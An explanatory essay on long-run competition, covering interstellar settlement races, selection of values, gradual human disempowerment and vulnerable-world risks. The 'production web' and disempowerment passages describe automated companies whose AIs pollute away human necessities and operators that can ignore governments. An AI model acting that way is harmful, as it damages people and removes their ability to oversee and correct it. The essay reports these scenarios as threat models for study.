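A weapon meant only to destroy its target doesn't have to slow down on arrival. A laser beam arrives without warning, but if it is fired from a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, the information used to aim it will be 5 million years old when it arrives. The beam can hit a star or planet whose path is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that keeps changing course. A guided projectile can correct its aim, but at 90% of light speed it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives a watchful defender plenty of time to push it off course.

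Sandberg adds that an advanced defender could burn its own resources to keep an invader from getting them. This deters an invader that wants the resources, but not one like the spiteful threatener described earlier, which would accept a loss to make the defender lose more. The argument that holdings would be secure is therefore much stronger when the invaders are Locusts, who want more territory, than when they are spiteful or malevolent actors.

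### What speed costs

Even if both civilisations keep what they settle, they might burn most of it in the race. Sandberg considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of the matter for a launch into probes and burns the rest to accelerate them, he calculates that they travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light.

| Share of launch budget burned | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years behind a light beam after 1 million light-years |
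|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 155,000 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 99.995% | 50 |

Each step saves less time than the one before, but even a small saving can decide who claims a star, because a rival that arrives 5,000 years later may find a well-defended colony.

Physics limits how fast probes can usefully travel. At very high speeds, the thin gas between stars acts on a probe as a beam of radiation. A cube one metre across would get hot enough to melt iron at about 99.7% of light speed, and grains of dust would hit it with the energy of bombs. Narrower or better-shielded probes could go faster, but Sandberg expects every design to reach some limit beyond which more energy gives neither side an advantage.

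He also concludes that launching probes at very high speed would use only a very small share of all resources. By his figures, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

Before the limit is reached, the richer group wins because it can send the same probes to the same places faster. A poorer group can sometimes overtake a careless rival by settling nearby stars first. In one of Sandberg's examples, group 1 flies directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 would need 361 years to fly directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. Group 1 could have used the same strategy, so good planning can make up for a smaller starting share only if the other side plans badly.

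### More ships instead of faster ones

Racers who have reached the speed limit can still improve their chances by sending more probes. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets and notes that building more of them could use up any amount of resources.

In the standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Suppose A and B each own 50 units and compete for a new galaxy worth 100. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A expects to end up with 50 − *a* + 100*a*/(*a* + *b*). Each does best by spending 25 if the other does too, so together they use up half of what they own. With five equal competitors, the total spent rises to 80 units, and with ten it rises to 90.

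Adding regard weights gives:

| Regard weights | A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Both ½ | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| A ½, B 0 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33% |
| Both −1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the third row, A could match B's spending and have an even chance, but by its own values it does better to give way, because it minds the waste and partly welcomes B's success. This is a problem for the idea, described in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans have an analogous one. If that holds, humans who start with 99% of the world's resources might expect to keep 99% of the influence. Copying works best when the total is fixed. In a race that destroys part of the prize, a side like A can copy its rival's strategy and still end up worse off than if it had given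 way.

The contest model may exaggerate the waste, because it assumes that extra ships always improve the odds and that racers can use up their resources quickly. The Sun radiates less than a ten-millionth of its mass-energy in a million years. If colonists can use only starlight and they settle a galaxy within that time, they will use almost none of their stars' mass-energy during the race. But if they can turn matter directly into energy, for instance by feeding it to small black holes, they could use up a star fast enough to affect the race.

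Much also depends on how far ships can fly without stopping. If they can reach any galaxy directly, most of the contest may be over before colonies in between have grown enough to join in. If they have to stop often, every new colony has targets within range and a reason to use the resources it has just acquired to reach them.

The argument that a race for speed alone would burn most of the universe's resources looks weak, given the physical limits and the few resources needed for launches. It is much less clear whether fleets of extra ships or the fear of attack would do so. Patience alone would not prevent it, because two patient civilisations with different plans for the same galaxy could each gain by burning more resources than the other, even though both want to stop eventually.

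### Claims agreed before launch

In the two-player contest, each side expects to end up with 75 units. If they instead agree to split the new galaxy and send only the few ships they need, each gets close to 100. Once their claims are secure, they can also trade them, as in the earlier example of the Milky Way.

Sandberg thinks early rules matter because groups lose the ability to coordinate as they spread out. He does not expect settlement itself to waste much, but he warns that bad rules, or none, could lead to major waste once the groups are out of contact. One danger is that rivals would use resources too soon, since a group that fears attack has less reason to save them. Computation needs less energy in a colder universe, and he cites an estimate that using resources now instead of in the far future could reduce the amount of computation they support by a factor of 10³⁰.

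Groups may have time to negotiate before they launch, because waiting for better technology can get them to their destination sooner. On a journey of a billion light-years, a spacecraft that is faster by one billionth of light speed can leave a year later and arrive no later. However, a group that expects its rivals to outspend it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

While technology is still improving, others can punish such a launch by overtaking the ship. If a group breaks the agreement by sending a ship at 90% of light speed to a star 1,000 light-years away, an enforcer whose ships fly at 99% can wait up to 101 years and still arrive first. If the cheat flies at 99% and the enforcer at 99.5%, the enforcer has to launch within about five years. Once both can fly at the maximum possible speed, the enforcer cannot catch up. Hanson gives another reason why the opportunity to enforce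 an agreement is temporary. While the economy near Earth is growing fast, those who stay there can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away, but they lose this advantage as growth slows.

The parties could also make the agreement self-enforcing by inspecting one another's probes before launch, or by sending joint probes to occupy each region first and hold it for its agreed owner. Settled systems seem easy to defend, so a party that cheated later would probably fail to take them. This would work only if the parties could verify the probes' goals and those goals did not change.

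An agreement to divide territory has an advantage over an agreement to slow down, because each side can still fly as fast as is worthwhile within its own share. Slowing down would leave more of the universe to any alien civilisations that are also expanding. As calculated earlier, cutting speed by about a fifth halves the volume that settlers can reach in a given time.

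## Which values survive long competition

A group that never loses a battle can still lose most of its influence if its rivals grow faster. Groups grow by having children, copying software, reinvesting profits or settling new territory, and some values may help with this more than others. In the long run, some groups could control most of the world's resources simply because their values helped them grow.

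### How a small difference in growth adds up

The replicator equation describes this process. If a type holds a share *x* of the total and grows at rate *g*, its share changes at the rate

*x* × (*g* − *ḡ*),

where *ḡ* is the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. A type gains share only while it grows faster than the average.

Suppose a type starts with 1% of the total and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of its share to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(0.01*t*) over *t* years. After 500 years that factor is e⁵, or about 148, so the ratio is about 148 to 99 and the type holds about 60% of the total.

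| Years | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 250 | 11% |
| 500 | 60% |
| 750 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

The change is easy to miss in the first century. Its size depends on the growth gap multiplied by time, so a gap of 0.1 points produces the same result in 5,000 years and a gap of 10 points in 50 years.

An actor can grow richer even as its share of total wealth falls. If the two types grow at 2% and 3% a year, the slower one falls to 40% of the total after 500 years but has about 22,000 times as much as it started with. An actor with saturating preferences would have little reason to mind. Once total resources stop growing, though, an actor whose share keeps falling also has less and less, and may eventually be unable to meet even modest wants.

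Values affect actors' shares only by changing growth rates. An actor that gives up growth to help others loses share, though it does not mind this if it is fully aligned with them. Spite can raise an actor's share when it has only one rival, since giving up one point of growth to reduce the rival's growth by two leaves the actor growing faster relative to the rival. With many rivals, a spiteful actor falls behind all those it did not attack.

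### Minds that outsource themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines two futures in which this kind of selection removes what people care about while technology keeps advancing and wealth keeps growing.

In the first, people upload their minds to computers and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can rent specialist modules for arithmetic, for language, and eventually for decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. The economy might end up full of complex, intelligent systems, none of which is conscious.

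Bostrom worries that no conscious beings would be left to benefit from all the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

If modules work well only when they fit one another closely, whole minds like ours could remain the most efficient design. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds may be efficient only for biological brains, which cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data directly.

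In Bostrom's second future, workers stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. People value humour, love, games and art for their own sake. Bostrom thinks our inclination towards them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help a digital worker competing against others that never take a break.

We might hope that some of these pleasures would survive as signals. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can grow and carry one so large, and lavish parties or difficult art may advertise human qualities in a similar way. Bostrom is sceptical. If digital minds could inspect one another's code, as some of the bargaining schemes described earlier require, they would have less need for such displays.

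The long record of evolutionary progress gives little reassurance about the future either. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would live on the remaining planets and see a record of success in their past.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that selection would lead to one of these futures by default. If it would, he argues, only a singleton could prevent it, by changing which traits help minds to multiply. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes a stronger claim, that competition will gradually destroy all human values unless a "Gardener" with those values takes charge of the whole universe.

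### Workers who can be copied

Digital minds matter to this argument because they could multiply quickly. Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Human reproduction is slow, and most people want far fewer children than they could have. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would not have to grow up first.

Suppose the average digital worker earns 1,000 times what it costs to run, and the number of workers doubles every week. Even if the economy doubled every year, which would be extraordinary by today's standards, average income would fall to the cost of running a worker in about ten weeks. Settling space would not help for long, because the territory ships can reach, even at light speed, grows only as a power of time, while the population grows exponentially.

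Employers have a reason to keep copying uploads until one more would produce only as much as it costs to run. Suppose that when there are *n* copies, another produces 100/√*n* units and costs 1 unit to run. With 100 copies, another adds 10 units, so making it is profitable. At 10,000 copies, another adds only 1 unit, and copying stops being profitable. If wages match what the last copy produces, workers then earn just enough to stay running. This can happen even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, as long as a few are willing. Bostrom adds that without limits on copying, a guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt whoever paid it.

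Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes such a world, calling uploads "ems". Ems on subsistence wages would not necessarily be miserable, since selection might favour workers who enjoy their jobs, and the owners of scarce land and hardware could become very rich. Subsistence wages still threaten values, because a worker with no surplus cannot spend anything on what it cares about, and a worker that tries may be replaced by one that does not.

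### How farming spread

Competition may have led to an unwelcome outcome before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is agriculture.

Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Under the replicator equation, a growth advantage of 0.1 percentage points a year would have taken farmers from 1% of the population to 60% in 5,000 years, regardless of how good their lives were.

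The evidence that nobody chose the spread of farming is indirect. In an interview on Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi acknowledges that there are no memoirs by people who became farmers reluctantly, and he regards his account as a plausible reading of the evidence. Individual families may well have chosen to farm, but no one could have chosen a world of farmers, because global coordination was impossible. An unchosen future need not be a bad one, since farming eventually made modern wealth possible. Assadi asks only whether anyone could have chosen differently, and leaves open whether the outcome was good.

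Choice seems to play a larger part today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a period in which economies grow so much faster than populations that people are rich enough to keep beliefs and habits that do not help them survive.

Assadi gives two reasons why it may end. Growth per person must stop if a fixed stock of resources can produce only so much wealth, and population growth could then bring incomes back to subsistence. Selection has also had little time to act, because technology keeps changing which practices are useful. A practice with an advantage of one percentage point a year would increase its share from 1% to only 1.6% in 50 years. A long period of stagnation would let the same practice spread almost everywhere.

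Rapid technological change therefore interrupts selection, while fast copying speeds it up. If the population of one kind of digital mind grew one percentage point a day faster than the rest, its share of all digital minds could rise from 1% to 28% in a year.

A group can have far more children than others and still shrink if too few of them keep its values. Bostrom cites a 1953 study which found that Hutterite women, members of a Christian sect opposed to birth control, had nine children on average. That is 4.5 children per parent, so if all of them survived and had equally large families, the sect would need to keep more than 22% of them to grow. Assadi considers it an open question whether high-fertility groups will eventually dominate.

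An evolutionary future could become permanent if technology stagnates and the same practices stay advantageous forever. It could also become permanent if competition changes what the powerful want, so that once they can choose, they choose something their predecessors would have rejected. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future.

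### The danger of too little competition

Hanson has the opposite worry, that cultures will face too little competition. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak governments left past societies exposed to competition, which kept their cultures well adapted. More capable governments could let cultures drift into dysfunction without immediate consequences. In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he says that people are naturally lazy and selfish, and that cultural selection led them to work and plan for the future. He thinks the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that existed in the 1700s have since given way to a single world culture, leaving selection much less variety to work on.

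If Hanson is right, ending competition would not by itself let people choose their future, because cultural drift is no more deliberate than selection. But "adaptive" here means only that a culture tends to survive and spread, so a culture that worked its members to exhaustion could be very adaptive. His argument gives reason to worry that a badly run society will collapse or lose out to others, but it does little to show that the winners of a long competition would be worth preserving.

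### Whether patient altruists can keep up

The main objection to Bostrom and Alexander is that competition favours actors who patiently acquire resources, and altruists can do that too. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can first grow as fast as anyone else, much as the Eudaimonians in the previous section copy the Locusts.

Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on what they own. Consumers spend a fifth of this on enjoying themselves, so their wealth grows at 4%. Replicators reinvest everything because they care only about growth, and patient altruists do the same because they plan to do good later.

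| Type | Share at the start | Share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 98% | 0.2% |
| Patient altruists | 1% | 49.9% |
| Replicators | 1% | 49.9% |

Selection has almost eliminated the consumers, but the altruists have kept pace with the replicators. On this view, competition removes impatient and self-indulgent desires but leaves people's hopes for the distant future mostly intact.

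The argument holds only if altruists can delegate without slowing their growth much. As their wealth grows, they must rely on more managers, human or artificial, and check that these managers still share their aims. If the checks lower altruists' annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, altruists who start with as much wealth as replicators hold 27% of the two groups' combined wealth after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000.

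Goals also have to remain stable. If a thousandth of the altruists' wealth passes each year to managers who have become replicators, the altruists' share of the two groups' combined wealth falls from half to 18% after 1,000 years. Their share falls further than it would if they spent wealth on checks at the same rate, because whatever they lose goes to their rivals.

Advanced AI might greatly reduce both problems. Assadi points out that AI systems don't have to age or die, and that their owners might be able to reset any whose goals drifted. But people would first have to build systems with the right goals and be able to check those goals.

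For waiting to help, altruists must also be able to stop competing eventually and still hold what they own against rivals who are still growing, as with settled stars. If they start spending a fifth of their income on good works before then, they grow at 4% and fall behind as the consumers did.

Altruists may also have to accept doing harm in the meantime to stay competitive. If the cheapest digital workers suffer, an altruist who refuses to use them loses ground to one who accepts their suffering for the sake of a better future. Competition can therefore eliminate altruists with scruples about means as well as impatient ones, and leave only those willing to do almost anything to win.

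So the objection refutes the claim that competition must destroy every human value. But it covers only a narrow set of values, and many people also value treating others decently now.

### Losing control without an enemy

Competition could also take influence away from humans well before digital minds dominate the world, even if no AI seeks power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "production web" of companies that automate their management because automated companies do business faster. These companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow what the companies are doing. Eventually they use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

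Even if each AI serves its company's owners, the AIs may together destroy what those owners need to live, because each owner may gain from damage that falls mostly on others. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, each with a different owner. A company can earn 10 extra units by polluting, which does 50 units of damage spread evenly over all the owners. Its owner gains 10 units and loses 0.05, so an AI that serves only that owner pollutes. If every company pollutes, each owner gains 10 units and loses 50.

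An owner would refuse to pollute if they cared about each of the others more than about a fifth as much as about themselves, or if they owned an equal share of every company. But companies that refuse to pollute have less to reinvest, so they grow more slowly and lose market share. If their annual growth rate is 10 percentage points lower, polluters can go from 1% of the economy to 60% in 50 years. Laws against pollution can prevent this if governments can still enforce them.

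Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments may lose both the ability and the incentive to protect people. They say economies, states and cultures broadly serve humans because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting companies, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

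In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want largely because people spend what they earn from work. If AI does the work, much of that money will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it or ordinary people own a large part of the capital.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two levels of economic disempowerment, one of which is relative disempowerment. Suppose people receive 90 of an economy's 100 units, and the economy then grows to 10,000 units, of which they receive 500. They are more than five times richer, but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%, and most of the economy no longer responds to what they want.

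Absolute disempowerment occurs when people struggle to meet basic needs. If a family can pay 10 units a year for the land that grows its food and a data centre operator can pay 50, the family loses the land, even if most other goods have become almost free.

People might delay the change by refusing to use AI, but this would give their competitors an advantage. Expecting the change could speed it up. If students and employers think machines will soon do a job, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes human workers even less competitive.

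### Whether people would resist

The usual reply is that people would stop this through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company through which AI agents could act under human owners, argues that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political, because humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote will be enough. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less need to listen to its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which depend heavily on oil income. It recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so.

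The paper's claim that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty is too strong. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. That looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how the state earns its money. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers, and a highly automated state might not.

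Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In these scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas he expects people to organise and fight over AI. People's expectations about AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

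This is a fair criticism, though opposition can still fail. Strikes are powerful because employers need workers, so they lose power as AI improves. People who organise while companies and governments still depend on them therefore have a much better chance than those who wait until the harm is obvious.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for smaller signs of disempowerment by studying how people use language models in practice. It suggests that humans will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against fully independent AIs. If these teams are more productive but their work expresses different values from the work of people on their own, culture could change while humans still appear to be in charge. This is a plausible first step toward disempowerment, but one person's reliance on a chatbot is weak evidence about whether humanity can still govern itself.

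*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point of the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they bring to politics and the economy. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and weakened trust in institutions, but the 2014 work it cites cannot show what more recent AI systems have done. Job losses could also change politics first and culture later.

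Much depends on whether people could take power back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and no realistic way to restore it remains. A government that lets AI run its tax system can still change the rules or replace the software. It loses that control if nobody else can do the work and the AI's operators can ignore its orders. Even dictators used to need people to grow food and staff the army, and could fall if enough of them refused, but a regime with automated farms and an automated army would not have that weakness.

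## When many actors can each cause a catastrophe

A group that has lost every economic and military contest can still decide the future if it can cause a catastrophe. Once several actors have that ability, survival depends on none of them ever using it.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a war that destroys civilisation, and that these chances are independent. Civilisation then has a 99.1% chance of surviving a year (0.999⁹) and about a 41% chance of surviving a century (0.999⁹⁰⁰). Now suppose technology gives ten thousand actors the same power, and each is a hundred times less likely to use it. The chance of surviving a year falls to about 90%, and the chance of surviving a century falls to about 1 in 22,000.

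In general, if *n* actors each have a small yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*), or roughly e^(−*npt*).

To keep the total risk from rising, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe therefore has to fall in proportion to the number of actors. For a 90% chance of surviving a century, each of nine actors can have a yearly chance of about 1 in 8,500, but each of ten thousand can have a yearly chance of only about 1 in 9.5 million.

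The 0.1% is invented, and experts disagree widely about the real figure. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. That implies an average risk of more than 1.6% a year over the 42 years when both had the bomb, compared with 0.9% a year for the nine states combined in the example. Other scholars think the risk was always very low.

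A civilisation cannot last forever under a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, however small. If the risk in the nine-state example halved every 25 years, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 72%. With ten thousand actors it would be about 3%.

### When the actors' choices are connected

The actors may not be independent. If all ten thousand would either act together or hold back together, as copies of one AI system might, they would count as a single actor, and the chance of surviving a century would be 99.9%. Weaker correlation between actors also raises the chance of survival. Suppose it is equally likely that all nine states pose a yearly risk of 0.2% each or that none poses any risk. The average yearly risk per state is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving a century rises from 41% to about 58%.

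Correlation has the opposite effect when a catastrophe requires many attacks. Suppose ten thousand people each have a 1% chance of destroying a city, and civilisation could survive the loss of 200 cities. If they decide independently, they will almost certainly destroy between 70 and 130 cities. If they all make the same decision, there is a 1% chance that they will destroy ten thousand cities. One attack could also inspire others, which would raise each person's chance of attacking above 1%.

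### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass, but people would hide some. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be destroyed. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He thinks humanity was lucky, because nobody knew bombs would be hard to make before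 doing the physics.

The Vulnerable World Hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and states have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

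He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few individuals or small groups who want destruction | Easily made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors with strong incentives to use destructive force | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many actors who each do slight damage for ordinary gain | Much worse global warming |
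| 0 | Well-meaning actors who overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. The regard weight cannot represent such people (see the first section). In types 2a and 2b, ordinary motives are enough. A government might strike first out of fear, and a commuter drives to work because it is convenient.

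Better values would therefore help more in some cases than in others. In type 2a, a friendlier attitude among a few governments could be enough. Bostrom notes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

For type 2b, he imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt half the population. If people became more altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a 2% saving instead of 1%, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

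In type 1, even halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a catastrophe would take. Suppose the residual contains 10,000 destroyers, and the number needed is equally likely to be 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000. Halving the residual to 5,000 helps only if a catastrophe needs more than 5,000 destroyers. If the odds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the probability of that is about 7.5%.

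In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme, unlikely cases lead to bad policy. His point about data is a good objection to the claim that small groups are already becoming more dangerous, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, since a single discovery could make mass destruction easy without any earlier trend.

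### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and stronger global governance. He thinks halting all invention is neither realistic nor desirable, and he expects that avoiding particular dangerous technologies would give only partial protection. That leaves policing for destructive individuals and global governance for states, though some cases would require both. For example, if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone.

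To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems scan for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever the systems flag. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP, at $140 per person per year.

It would also have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If any one of them could end civilisation, the police would need a 99.9987% chance of stopping each one to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million people, or a thousand for every real plotter.

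Bostrom himself lists several dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to act unconventionally. It also wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another. Stronger control at home might even make wars worse, as conscription and war propaganda did in the past.

Bostrom warns that if people wait for a specific threat before accepting these dangers, they might have only days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He suggests building the capacity early and using little of it. This would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use.

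In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) also wants surveillance that does not rely on a trusted authority. He points to encryption that lets companies screen DNA orders without reading them, and to nuclear inspections that confirm a claim without revealing secrets. These methods are promising for narrow tasks, but he does not think anyone yet knows how to build a general version.

### Which actors to fear

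Narrow safeguards work best if governments know whom to watch. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether biological danger comes mainly from many weak actors or a few strong ones. In their model, an attacker must succeed at every step, and stronger actors are more likely to succeed at each one. They conclude that if an attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though there are far more weak actors. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

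A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose ten states each have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, a million individuals each have a 10% chance, and all of them try.

| Steps | States expected to succeed | Individuals expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10,000 |

Technology can make individuals more dangerous by removing some of the steps needed to cause a catastrophe or by making each step easier. If there are eight steps, doubling an individual's chance of completing each one multiplies the number who succeed by 2⁸, or 256.

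One very hard step can stop nearly everyone. If each person had only a 0.01% chance of completing one of the four steps, 0.1 people would succeed on average instead of 100. For nuclear weapons, the hard step is obtaining fissile material. Nielsen reports that at least two people produced plausible designs for homemade bombs after reading a book on the subject, but neither design is useful without that material.

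A state capable of an attack may have more to lose from one, so capability alone doesn't determine the risk. A state also contains many people who might misuse its weapons. According to an account Bostrom cites, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases during the coup attempt of August 1991.

### When everyone means well

Even if every actor cares only about the common good, some may misjudge what serves it. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them and had not, but one release was enough for the rabbits to multiply and destroy large areas of farmland.

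Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model this problem. Each of *N* actors estimates the value of an initiative with some random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the true value *V* is negative, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *F*(1) is about 0.84. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so 58% of the time.

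| Actors | Chance if the true value is −1 | Chance if the true value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

When more actors can take an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, the decision depends increasingly on whoever most overestimates its benefits. Better information would help. If advice from AI systems halved the standard deviation of the actors' errors, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a step whose true value is −1 would fall from 58% to 11%. If the same adviser led all five to make identical errors of the original size, the chance would instead be 16%, because they would all make the same decision.

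Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, unless sharing is itself the danger. Each can be more cautious, taking into account that its decision matters only when all the others have chosen not to act. Or they can leave the decision to the group, an existing institution or one chosen member.

Greater caution also blocks some good initiatives. In one version of the model, four actors do best if each acts only when its estimate of an initiative's value is above 1. This reduces the chance that someone goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also reduces the chance for one worth +1 from over 99.9% to 94%. A majority vote among five actors does better still, approving the bad initiative 3% of the time and the good one 97% of the time. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974 when they paused research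 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could agree on safety rules.

Giving each of five actors a veto would create the reverse problem, because at least one would block the good initiative 58% of the time.

One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a fair vote might include those affected by the decision. They also accept that some rebellion was useful when people deferred too much to authority. The case for asking others first is much stronger when a mistake could kill billions, though none of these remedies would restrain someone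 who wanted to cause harm.

### What AI has added so far

AI could give weak actors some of the skills they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They produced a type of virus used in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off.

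Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped, since the statistical range includes both a sharp reduction in success and more than a doubling. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

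The same 1.4-fold improvement, applied independently to eight steps, would make overall success about 15 times as likely. The trial gives little support for such a large effect, since the same analysis estimated only a 1.3-fold improvement for the three core tasks together.

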